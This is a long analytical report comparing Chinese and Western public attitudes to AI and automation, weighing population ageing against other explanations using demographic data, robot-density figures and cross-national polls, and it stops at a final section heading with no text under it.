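# Public attitudes to AI and automation in China and the West, and the role of population ageing

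## The question and the background: attitudes, workforces and robots

People in China and the West view artificial intelligence (AI) and robots differently. In international polls, large majorities in China expect AI to do more good than harm, while people in North America and Europe are more divided and often fear job losses. The technology differs much less. In both places, office workers use similar chatbots and car plants use similar welding arms.

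A common explanation for the gap is population ageing, a rise in the share of older people caused by low birth rates and longer lives. China's workforce is shrinking. On this account, the Chinese public sees machines as a way to keep the economy productive with fewer workers, and so has less reason to see them as a threat to jobs.

The explanation merges two claims, that ageing makes firms automate and that ageing makes people support automation. The first holds that scarce workers cost more, so a machine pays for itself sooner. Either claim could be true without the other. A factory owner who cannot find welders may buy robots while the remaining welders resent them, and a public may like AI for reasons unrelated to ageing. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body,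 expects demographic change and labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand for robots. This forecast is about the firms that buy robots and does not cover their workers' attitudes.

Automation here means using machines or software, including industrial robots and AI, to do tasks that people did before. Displacement means losing a job, or some of its tasks, to a machine or program. For example, a bookkeeper whose software now processes the invoices has lost tasks but may well keep the job.

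"The West" covers the United States, Canada and the countries of Europe, with the United States and Germany as the main cases for population and robot figures. Japan and South Korea serve as comparison cases because they are rich Asian countries with old populations. Japanese respondents have some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI in the polls collected in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), although Japan should be among the most favourable countries if ageing alone made a public favourable to AI. Some of those statements express nervousness, so the low rates may partly reflect a general reluctance to agree.

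### Four attitudes that polls mix up

In this report, AI optimism means agreeing that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. A person can be optimistic in this sense and still feel uneasy about AI. Stanford HAI reported that 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, while the share who said AI products made them nervous rose to 52%. These two shares add up to 111%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 11% were both optimistic and nervous.

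Trust is a separate attitude, and people may place it in the AI system, the company that built it, or the government that is supposed to regulate it. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with a global average of 54%. Americans who do not trust their government to do this may still find AI products useful.

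Another attitude is the expectation that a machine or program will replace one's own job. Pollsters often ask about jobs in general rather than the respondent's own. Stanford HAI reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but someone can believe that and still think their own job is safe. The expectation also differs from automation anxiety, which is a worker's worry about losing a job to machines or software. Whether the expectation turns into worry depends partly on the worker's exit option, which is what they could do after losing the job, such as finding a similar one or returning to family land. For example, a machinist two years from a pension might think replacement likely but not worry about it.

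The last of the four is support for adoption by firms or government. This is a view about what ought to happen, such as whether the state should subsidise factory robots or whether employers should be free to replace clerks with software. Using AI is poor evidence of such support. More than 80% of employees in China say they use AI at work at least semi-regularly, but some may do so because a manager told them to.

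Keeping the four attitudes separate matters because setting a Chinese figure for optimism beside an American figure for job losses compares two questions as well as two countries. The ageing explanation is mostly about the last two attitudes. It predicts that people in a country short of workers will feel less threatened at work and want more machines, which is narrower than predicting that they will like AI in general.

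Survey results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet, who are often more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. This difference is serious in China because its cities and countryside are so unequal.

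### An ageing population and a later retirement

China's population has been falling since 2022 (CommBank, *China's population falls for fourth straight year*, 2026), and the fall is speeding up. Official figures show a population of 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, down 3.39 million in a year, after a drop of 1.39 million in 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). There were 11.31 million deaths in 2025 and 7.92 million births, the fewest since records began in the 1950s, according to the Bank of Finland's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026). In 2019 there were 14.7 million births.

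China's statisticians define the working-age population as people aged 16 to 59. BOFIT reports that this group shrank by 6.6 million in 2025, or about 0.8%, to 851 million. The group is shrinking because the very large generation born in the 1960s is passing 60. The collapse in births has not yet contributed, since a child born in 2025 will not turn 16 until 2041.

In the table, China's figures are for 2025, and its age shares come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), which sampled 20.5 million people. The other countries' figures are rounded from national statistics for 2024 and 2025, and their birth figures are for 2024. The median ages, which divide each population into a younger and an older half, are United Nations estimates for 2025. The working-age share covers ages 15 to 64 for every country so that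 the figures are comparable.

| | China | United States | Germany | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 1,405 | 342 | 84 | 123 | 52 |
| Births per year (millions) | 7.9 | 3.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Share aged 15–64 | 69% | 65% | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Share aged 65 and over | 16% | 18% | 23% | 29% | 20% |
| Median age | 40 | 38–39 | 45–46 | 50 | 45–46 |

By these measures China is not an especially old country. Its median age is close to the American one and well below the German, and a larger share of its people are of working age than in the United States, Germany or Japan. If the level of ageing determined attitudes, Germans should be more hopeful about machines than the Chinese. China stands out for the speed of its demographic change, with annual births falling by almost half in six years. The ageing explanation therefore requires that people respond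 to the pace of change, or to what they expect for the coming decades. Official accounts also do not describe a labour shortage as having arrived. In its account of the 2025 data, the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) described the labour force as still "abundant" and improving in quality, and ageing as a source of both challenges and opportunities.

The government's most direct response has been to keep people at work longer. In September 2024 the standing committee of China's legislature approved the first general rise in the retirement age since the 1950s, and it began to take effect in January 2025. Over 15 years the retirement age will rise from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in managerial and professional posts, and from 50 to 55 for women in blue-collar ones. It goes up by one month every four months, or every two months for blue-collar women. A man who turned 60 in January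 2025 therefore had to work one extra month, while a man born in late 1976 will work until 63.

Workers who have paid into the pension system for long enough may retire up to three years before their new retirement age, though never before the old one, and they may stay up to three years beyond it if their employer agrees. From 2030 the minimum contribution period will also rise in stages from 15 years to 20. Pension finance is a large part of the motive, since fewer contributors have to support more pensioners.

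The official working-age population covers people aged 16 to 59, so a man who works until 63 under the reform still leaves it at 60. The official count will therefore fall faster than the number of people available for work. The reform gives employers who need experienced workers some time. It is less clearly good for young people looking for a first job, although economists disagree about whether older workers who stay on take jobs from the young.

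### Too few workers and too few jobs for graduates

While the working-age population shrinks, young people in Chinese cities have great trouble finding work. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2026, according to *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), published by the business news service Caixin. That equalled the highest rate since the statistics bureau adopted its current method. Macao News reported the same rate for August 2025, when more than 12 million university graduates entered the job market.

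Youth unemployment is always high in August, because new graduates start looking for work all at once. The bureau expected the rate to fall afterwards, and by October it had fallen slightly, to 17.2%, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The rate was 7.3% for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59. The overall urban rate was 5.1%, within the government's target of around 5.5%, which Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) cites. The labour market is therefore stable for people in mid-career but very hard for people who are starting out.

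The youth unemployment rate was 21.3% in June 2023. That August the bureau stopped publishing it, saying that it wanted to study how to treat students who look for work before they graduate, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Fortune*. The replacement series excludes students, so the published numbers alone are not enough to tell whether 18.9% today is better or worse than 21.3% then. Both series cover only towns and cities and measure unemployment as a share of young people who work or want to work, so 18.9% does not mean that nearly one in five of all young Chinese people is jobless.

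A shrinking workforce and a shortage of jobs can coexist because workers are not interchangeable. According to Macao News, officials acknowledge a mismatch between young people's skills and the jobs on offer, as well as weak demand in the economy. The National Bureau of Statistics of China counts 272 million people with a college or university education, and many recent graduates hope for office work, so factory vacancies for machine operators do not help them much. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists' writing on the subject, found both concerns together: ageing may encourage firms to automate, while openings for graduates shrink and the number of graduates keeps rising.

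China's household registration system, the hukou, ties access to local public services to a registered home place. The National Bureau of Statistics of China puts the "floating population", people who live away from their place of registration and outside its city, at 358 million, about a quarter of the country. A village hukou can limit a migrant worker's access to schools or benefits in the city where they work. It can also come with a claim to family land, which some migrants can return to if they lose their jobs, an option that a laid-off worker in Ohio or the Ruhr does not have.

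This makes it harder to predict how Chinese people as a whole would feel about machines if ageing is the explanation. An employer in a factory district may struggle to find workers every week, but a 23-year-old with a new degree faces a shortage of jobs and will have heard about the labour shortage mainly from the news.

### Robots in use

An industrial robot, as the IFR counts them, is a programmable, multi-jointed machine used in production. In 2011, China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea each installed similar numbers of them (bne IntelliNews, *New industrial robots installed per year*, 2026). In 2025, China installed 354,000, which was 59% of the world total and about 2.7 times as many as the other four countries combined (IFR, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026). Almost three quarters of China's new robots went to electronics plants,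 carmakers, and metal and machinery firms, according to Xinhua, so factory workers in those industries have felt the change most.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The 2025 densities below come from an IFR release of November 2026, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

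| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

China ranks 19th in the world on robot density, somewhat above the global average of 152. In *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, the IFR wrongly ranked China third for 2023 because it assumed the country had about 37 million manufacturing workers. Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, traced that number to a statistical yearbook whose conventions date from the command economy and miss many private firms. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, not counting the self-employed. A density of 470 with 37 million workers implies roughly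 1.7 million robots. The same number of robots spread over 105 million workers gives a density of about 167.

The IFR has since adopted the newer employment data. Its *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put China's robot density for 2024 at 567, but a release in April 2026 cut that figure to 166. Studies and news stories from before the revision use the old numbers, and any argument that China is more robotised than Germany or Japan depends on them.

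The corrected figures show that China has a very large number of robots, but so many factory workers that it still has fewer robots per worker than Germany or the United States. Robot density in China rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, Evertiq reports, compared with about 24% in North America and 35% in the European Union. These figures don't include software, so they would not change if a company hired fewer junior accountants because a program now did their work. Many of China's unemployed graduates are looking for that kind of office work.

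## Polls that ask the same questions in China and the West

The polling company Ipsos runs an annual online survey, the AI Monitor, which asks people in different countries the same questions at about the same time so that their attitudes can be compared. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. Earlier editions supplied the worldwide figures on benefits and nervousness that Stanford HAI published.

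| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | China | United States | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | +47 |
| AI makes me excited | 83% | 33% | +50 |
| AI makes me nervous | 40% | 64% | −24 |
| AI will be better for the national economy | 77% | 24% | +53 |
| AI will be better for the job market | 55% | 18% | +37 |
| AI will be better for my job | 71% | 30% | +41 |
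| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years | 52% | 25% | +27 |

The two countries differ most on the economy. About three in four Chinese respondents expect AI to help their national economy, compared with about one in four Americans. Chinese respondents may see machines as the remedy for a shrinking workforce, or they may expect technology and incomes to keep rising together as they have for thirty years. The question does not distinguish between these reasons.

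The countries differ less in nervousness than in excitement. In China 40% of respondents are nervous, compared with 64% in the US. That gap of 24 points is about half the gap in excitement. Since 83% of Chinese respondents are excited, at least 23% must be both excited and nervous. In the US, where 33% are excited, the two groups may not overlap at all.

Ipsos interviewed an average of about 735 people per country. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than four points, so chance cannot explain differences of 24 to 53 points. However, Ipsos recruits from online panels, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than China's population as a whole, a bias that a larger sample would not correct.

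### Expecting replacement but staying hopeful

Among the workers Ipsos reaches in China, 52% think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years, about twice the American share. The Chinese figure was 43% in 2025. Chinese people's favourable view of AI therefore cannot be explained simply by a belief that it won't take their jobs.

The nine-point rise in one year is probably real. If 500 Chinese workers had answered each year, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points. But two years of data are only weak evidence of a trend.

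American workers show almost the reverse pattern. Only a quarter expect AI to replace their current job, but 18% of Americans think AI will improve the job market. In a Pew Research Center survey, which Stanford HAI also reports, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Many Americans seem to think AI will mostly take other people's jobs.

If the same Chinese workers answered both questions, at least 23% of them expect AI both to improve their job and to replace it. These answers seem contradictory, but several explanations are possible, and the Ipsos figures alone don't support one over another.

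People who expect to lose their current job may not expect to be out of work. A bank clerk might expect software to take over her counter work and the bank to move her to advising customers. Another worker might plan to change employers within five years anyway. Workers with options like these may worry little about automation, and the Ipsos question does not measure that worry.

The ageing explanation applies a similar idea to the whole country. If more people retire each year than start work, AI could take over many jobs without leaving more people unemployed. Workers who reasoned like this could expect AI to replace them and still be hopeful about the job market. But this would explain the poll only if respondents were thinking of the shrinking workforce and gave it more weight than the shortage of graduate jobs that many of them see in their own families.

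In the opinion article *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (2026), Wei begins by arguing that the two countries have fundamentally different economic outlooks and job prospects. People who expect their economy to grow may assume that new jobs will replace old ones. But youth unemployment is so high in Chinese cities that current job prospects are unlikely to explain why young people there are hopeful. Wei's explanation is more plausible if it refers to the future they expect.

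Some workers may also see AI mainly as something that changes who wins the competition for jobs. 刘 (2026), in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"), reported on a survey by the internet company Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai, in which 62.0% of respondents worried that people who understand AI better would replace them. Fewer feared being replaced by AI itself. People who worry about losing out to more skilled users can learn the tools themselves, so they may be both hopeful and anxious. Answers also depend heavily on the question. Only 40% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents are nervous about AI, but most respondents in the Tencent and Fudan survey worry about a threat to their jobs that AI creates.

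Some of the apparent optimism may be fear. *China's Last Bus*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, accepts that Chinese enthusiasm for AI seems real, but argues that optimism and fear can look identical from the outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who spends her evenings on an AI course may love the technology or fear being laid off. A columnist at the news site Semafor goes further, contrasting the official enthusiasm for AI with a society that is much less certain about it.

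People in some countries are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which might also explain part of the difference. This could raise the Chinese figures for benefits, excitement and replacement. It can't be the whole explanation, because it would also raise the figure for nervousness, which is lower in China than in the United States.

### Trust in AI and in employers

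People may also be calm about the prospect of replacement because they trust those who will manage it. Edelman, a public relations firm that regularly surveys trust, asked about this more directly than Ipsos did. Its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) is based on an online survey of about 1,000 adults in each of five countries, conducted between 17 and 27 October 2025. The table omits the fifth country, Brazil. Several questions concerned generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

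| Edelman, October 2025 | China | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| "Embrace" the growing use of AI | 54% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| "Reject" the growing use of AI | 10% | 49% | 42% | 46% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's work lives | 71% | 40% | 51% | 42% |
| People like me will be left behind | 26% | 54% | 49% | 58% |
| Business leaders will be honest about job cuts | 61% | 30% | 38% | 31% |
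| Comfortable with my employer's use of AI (employees) | 74% | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| Use AI in my job at least weekly (employees) | 60% | 37% | 38% | 37% |

Edelman's labels for two of these rows are stronger than the answers they cover. Respondents rated their feelings about AI as resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate. Edelman counted the first two answers as rejecting AI and the last two as embracing it. The 49% of Americans who "reject" AI therefore include people who are only hesitant, and the 54% of Chinese who "embrace" it exclude those who are comfortable with it. Even so, Chinese and Western answers differ widely. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 Chinese respondents distrusted AI, too few for Edelman to analyse as a group.

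China and the United States have also moved further apart in their trust in AI. Between November 2023 and October 2025, trust rose by nine points in China and two in the United States. It rose by ten points in Britain and six in Germany.

The questions about work lives, being left behind and honesty about job cuts each made respondents choose between two opposite outcomes. This tends to exaggerate how firmly people hold their views, since someone who expects little change has to pick a side. But it avoids the bias that arises when people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The Chinese answers to all three questions were still much more hopeful than the Western ones.

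Edelman found that poorer Chinese respondents were no more pessimistic about generative AI than well-off Western ones. In the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 38% of the richest quarter in Britain, 40% in Germany and 47% in the United States. Age made little difference to trust in AI in China, which was 88% among adults under 35 and 86% among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, trust fell from 59% to 18% between the same age groups.

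The most useful result for the puzzle about replacement comes from Edelman's data on employees in all five countries. Among those who agreed that generative AI would soon do their current job entirely, 43% embraced AI, compared with 26% of those who disagreed. But employees who felt AI was making their jobs less secure were less likely to embrace it. Only 21% of them did, compared with 50% of those who felt AI was making their jobs more secure.

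Expecting a machine to do one's job and feeling insecure about it are therefore different attitudes, and they go with opposite views of AI. The combination Ipsos found in China is less odd than it looks, since it may also occur elsewhere. Part of the 17-point difference could arise simply because Chinese and Brazilian employees are more likely both to expect replacement and to like AI. Edelman published only the five-country average, so it is hard to know how strong the link is within China. Frequent users of AI may also be both more impressed by its abilities and fonder of it.

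Chinese employees appear to care whether AI eliminates jobs. Edelman asked employees whether they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they felt sure that their employer was using it to raise productivity and not to eliminate jobs. In China 69% said they would be, compared with 59% in the United States and 53% in Germany. The higher Chinese figure is only weak evidence of greater concern about jobs, because between 62% and 73% of Chinese respondents said they would be more enthusiastic under each of the 13 conditions that Edelman listed, including fewer frightening media stories.

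Trust in AI may be part of a wider trust in institutions. Edelman (2026) averages the shares of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations in each country. China and the United Arab Emirates score highest of the 28 countries, at 80, and the average is 57. The United States scores 47, South Korea 46, Germany and Britain 44 each, and Japan 38, the lowest. These scores fit the large gap in attitudes to AI between China and the rest, and may help to explain why Japanese respondents seldom agree with positive statements about AI. They fit less well within the West, where Americans trust their institutions slightly more than Germans and Britons do but trust AI slightly less.

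Trust in employers is more relevant to jobs. In Edelman's survey, 61% of Chinese respondents thought business leaders would be honest about job cuts caused by AI, which may give them less reason to fear sudden dismissal. In the same survey, 83% of Chinese respondents trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of Americans. Edelman did not ask people in China the equivalent question about government leaders.

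A widely reported 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First found that people in other countries distrust Chinese AI models. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) refers to this distrust, not to attitudes within China. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and China is not on GZERO Media's (2026) list of them. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* also states that Public First did not poll there. The poll does provide evidence about Western attitudes. According to GZERO Media, slightly more than one in three respondents counted AI among their main worries for the next five years, a larger share than chose immigration or energy security.

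### Germany is as calm as China but less hopeful

Attitudes to AI vary within the West. In the Ipsos poll, 41% of Germans are nervous about AI, almost the same share as in China and 23 points lower than in the United States. Yet in Edelman's survey Germans are about as unlikely as Americans to embrace AI, so they differ from the Chinese in their enthusiasm for it rather than their nervousness about it.

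Among Edelman's German respondents who used AI less than once a month, 41% gave having no need for it as a reason, 37% did not trust it and 26% were not interested, while only 8% felt uncomfortable with the technology. These answers suggest that people who distrust AI or see no need for it may well not be nervous about it. The ageing explanation tries to account for Chinese workers' lack of fear of machines, but in the German case there is little difference in fear to explain.

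Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in an older academic study that measured acceptance and fear of AI separately in German and Chinese samples. The Chinese participants were more accepting of AI, but the two groups did not differ in fear, according to the summary in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The study appeared in the year ChatGPT was released, so the pattern seems to have existed before AI became part of most people's daily lives.

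Brauner and colleagues compared the views of 52 participants from Germany and 60 from China. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next ten years, such as driving cars independently, raising the standard of living or destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 statements, chosen at random, on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how beneficial it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

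| Average rating across the statements | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12 | +22 |
| Personal risk | +4 | +18 |
| Benefit | +22 | +7 |
| Overall value | +20 | −12 |

The difference in likelihood could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Unlike Sindermann and colleagues, Brauner and colleagues found a difference in negative views of AI, with German participants seeing more risk. The two results are compatible if judging AI to be risky is different from feeling afraid of it. A person can think that AI will probably leak private data and rate this as a serious risk without being frightened.

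Brauner and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how strongly participants' overall view moved with the risks and benefits they saw. Risk and benefit had about equal weight for Chinese participants (−0.46 and +0.48), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for Germans (+0.72 and −0.34). The Chinese participants' favourable view therefore came from seeing fewer risks and more benefits in the same statements, not from ignoring risks.

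The Chinese group most valued the statements that AI would raise the standard of living, increase the wealth of many people and make society more sustainable. The German group gave its highest ratings to AI explaining its decisions, improving health and promoting innovation. The Chinese preference for broad economic gains resembles the Ipsos result on the national economy, but the ratings do not show that participants were thinking of a shortage of workers.

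The study's samples are far too small and selective to represent either country, so it is best used as a source of ideas about how opinions form. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants were young and well educated, and the Chinese group had a much higher share of women. Each participant rated 15 statements, so only about a dozen people in each country rated any given statement, and the results for single statements are very uncertain. On a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, the two groups did not differ significantly.

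One of those ideas is that media coverage influences attitudes to AI. Brauner and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese outlets present AI as modern and innovative, while German ones pay more attention to privacy and fakes. They also cite a study of Chinese media users by Cui and Wu (2019), which found that people who used media more saw more benefits in AI, but found no link between media use and how people saw its risks. If news coverage in China has this effect, it would raise hope without reducing fear, which is close to the difference between China and Germany in the Ipsos poll.

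Germans are also less accepting than Chinese people of several other technologies, including facial recognition and smart home devices, according to studies that Brauner and colleagues review. A smart thermostat does not replace a worker, so if Chinese people are more favourable to thermostats as well as to AI, part of the gap must have a broader cause than a shortage of workers.

### Emerging economies share China's optimism

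People in some other countries, as well as in China, are hopeful about AI. The largest academic survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each country. They randomly assigned each respondent questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, so the results do not depend only on what people think of chatbots.

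The Melbourne survey broadly confirms the Chinese result, at a lower level. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* reports that 69% of the survey's respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 16 points below the share in the Ipsos poll who see more benefits than drawbacks. Some of the difference may reflect a real rise in optimism over the 15 months or so between the surveys. Some probably comes from the questions, since "risks" is a more alarming word than "drawbacks", and some of the Melbourne respondents were thinking about software that screens job applicants. Both surveys found a clear majority in China, which matters more than the exact percentage.

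Gillespie and colleagues found a consistent divide between advanced economies and emerging ones, which include China under the International Monetary Fund's classification. In emerging economies 57% of people trust AI and 84% accept its use, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced ones. The groups also differ in age and education, but Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* notes that the differences in trust, acceptance and use remain after controlling for both.

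The gap in use is at least as wide. In China, 89% of respondents use AI tools at least every few months for personal, work or study purposes, compared with 61% in South Korea, 53% in the United States, 52% in Britain, 51% in Germany and 50% in Japan. The share is slightly higher than China's in India and Nigeria (both 92%), the United Arab Emirates (91%) and Egypt (90%).

AI is also popular in India, Nigeria and Egypt, which have young and growing populations, so a lack of workers does not explain its popularity there. This weakens the argument that AI is popular in China because the workforce is shrinking. Ageing might still add something in China's case, but a simpler explanation could cover all these countries. In a fast-changing economy, people may associate new technology with better living standards, and fewer of them may have comfortable office careers to lose.

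The contrast between richer and poorer countries predates ChatGPT. According to Brauner and colleagues, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries, not including China. Respondents in the United States, Canada and Australia mostly expressed worry about AI, while excitement dominated in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for describing AI as useful. Stanford HAI finds the most consistent optimism in Southeast Asia, so the Chinese figures are high by Western standards but fairly normal for the region, Japan aside.

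Frequent use of AI could cause optimism, result from it, or both. Edelman found that feeling well informed about AI and trusting it were the strongest predictors of enthusiasm for it, ahead of expecting it to improve one's life. This is an association in a single survey, so it doesn't show which came first. Both could be true if, for example, a curious person tries a chatbot, finds it helpful and then trusts it more.

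Rising use does not always make people more positive, however. Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, use of AI at work rose, but people in most of these countries came to see AI as less trustworthy. In Brazil, an emerging economy where optimism had been high, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought that its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

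By contrast, Edelman found that trust in AI in Brazil rose by 14 points between November 2023 and October 2025. Attitudes may have recovered after the Melbourne survey ended in January 2025. Or Brazilians may have come to trust the tools they used while becoming more worried about AI's effect on the country.

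## How far the Chinese poll figures can be trusted

In the Ipsos poll, 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. That 47-point gap could be misleading for several reasons. Chinese people who answer online surveys may differ from those who don't. Respondents may hide doubts about a technology their government promotes, or agree too readily with a pollster's statements. The questions may also have a slightly different meaning in Chinese. All of these are plausible, so it helps to estimate how many points each could account for.

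### People the online panels miss

Suppose Ipsos's relatively urban and well-educated sample speaks for 60% of Chinese adults and the other 40% feel about AI exactly as Americans do. The national figure would then be:

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 38 = 66%

That is still 28 points above the American figure. On this assumption some gap always remains, because any mixture of 85% and 38% is higher than 38%. The gap would fall below ten points only if the sample represented no more than about a fifth of adults.

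The gap would vanish only if the people the panel misses were more negative than Americans. If *u* percent of the people it misses see more benefits than drawbacks, the gap closes when the sample represents (38 − *u*) / (85 − *u*) of adults. The table shows the national figure under different assumptions.

| Share of adults the sample represents | If 38% of the others are optimistic | If 20% are | If none are |
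|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| 60% | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| 40% | 57% | 46% | 34% |
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| Share at which the gap vanishes | 0% | 28% | 45% |

These shares are assumptions, not estimates of how many adults the panel represents. But they show that sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if none of the adults the panel fails to represent were optimistic, it would have to represent less than 45% of adults for China's figure to fall to the American level.

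Smaller gaps are less reliable. If the sample represents 60% of Chinese adults and the rest answer as Americans do, the gap in nervousness falls from 24 points to 14, and the gap in expecting AI to replace one's job falls from 27 to 16.

The people whom online panels miss are probably less hopeful about AI than those they reach, though many may have no opinion. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) asked people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 44% of those with internet access said it would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. But 38% of those without access had no opinion or did not know.

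Farmers are another group that online panels tend to miss. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the 2019 edition of the same poll by occupation. Among farmers, fishers and other agricultural workers, 28% expected mostly harm from AI, the lowest share of any occupation, compared with 42% of construction and manufacturing workers. These figures are worldwide, so they are only weak evidence about rural China, but they suggest that it would be wrong to assume the missing Chinese respondents are hostile to AI.

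More education does not seem to make Chinese respondents much more optimistic about AI than the Ipsos sample. In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, whether AI would do more good than harm (*Survey*, 2024). Eighty per cent said it would, a slightly smaller share than in the Ipsos sample two years later.

### What random samples found

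The World Risk Poll is a better check on sampling because its 2019 and 2021 editions used probability samples in China. The polling company Gallup runs it for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022) reports that Gallup interviewed 3,500 people in China by mobile phone in 2021. The sample excluded only Tibet, which has less than 1% of the population, and had a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points.

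| World Risk Poll 2021 | AI will mostly help | AI will mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% |
| Japan | 62% | 13% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% |
| China | 56% | 13% |
| United States | 32% | 34% |

The gap between China and the United States remains, but it is about half the size of the gap in the Ipsos poll. Chinese respondents were 24 percentage points more likely than American respondents to expect AI to help and 21 points less likely to expect harm.

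The gap is smaller partly because 28% of Chinese respondents had no opinion or did not know. Among people who chose either help or harm, 81% in China and 48% in the United States chose help, a gap of 33 points. The remaining difference from Ipsos could come from its online sample, the wording of its question or real change over the five years between the polls.

A gap also appeared in 2019. Neudert and colleagues report that 59% of Chinese respondents expected AI to mostly help and only 9% expected it to mostly harm, compared with 41% and 47% in North America. Chinese optimism about AI therefore predates both ChatGPT and the fall in China's population.

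The gap with Europe is much less stable. In 2019, 38% of Europeans expected AI to help and 43% expected it to harm. By 2021, more people expected help than harm in every part of Europe, and Germans were about as hopeful as the Chinese, since the three-point difference in the table is within the margin of error. The Americans were the exception among these six countries in 2021.

Japanese respondents were also more hopeful than their low scores in the Ipsos polls suggest, which makes Japan weaker evidence against the ageing explanation.

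Some of the gap between America and China seems to be about religion. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, 58% of Americans said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 17% of people in East Asia. Among Americans who said this, 25% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. If just 17% of Americans were religious in this sense and each group kept its views, the American figure would rise from 32% to about 40%, closing a third of the gap with China. This is a real difference between the two populations, not a fault in the poll, but it has no obvious connection with a shortage of workers.

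Random samples also have problems, mainly because few people agree to take part. The median response rate in 2021 was 5.5% in East Asia and 6% in North America. People who agree to a phone interview about risk may differ from those who refuse, and random dialling cannot correct for that.

There is also no later edition to compare with the Ipsos poll. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed China through online panels in 2023 and 2025. In 2025, China was the only one of 140 countries and territories where it did so.

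Gallup tries to correct for this by setting quotas for age, gender, region and education. It then compares the panel with its own earlier surveys in China and gives more weight to groups the panel under-represents. Weighting can give a 60-year-old villager on the panel more influence on the result, but she may still answer differently from a neighbour who never goes online. The weighted panel is still not a probability sample, so the last one for China in this series dates from a year before ChatGPT appeared.

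### Whether respondents hide their doubts

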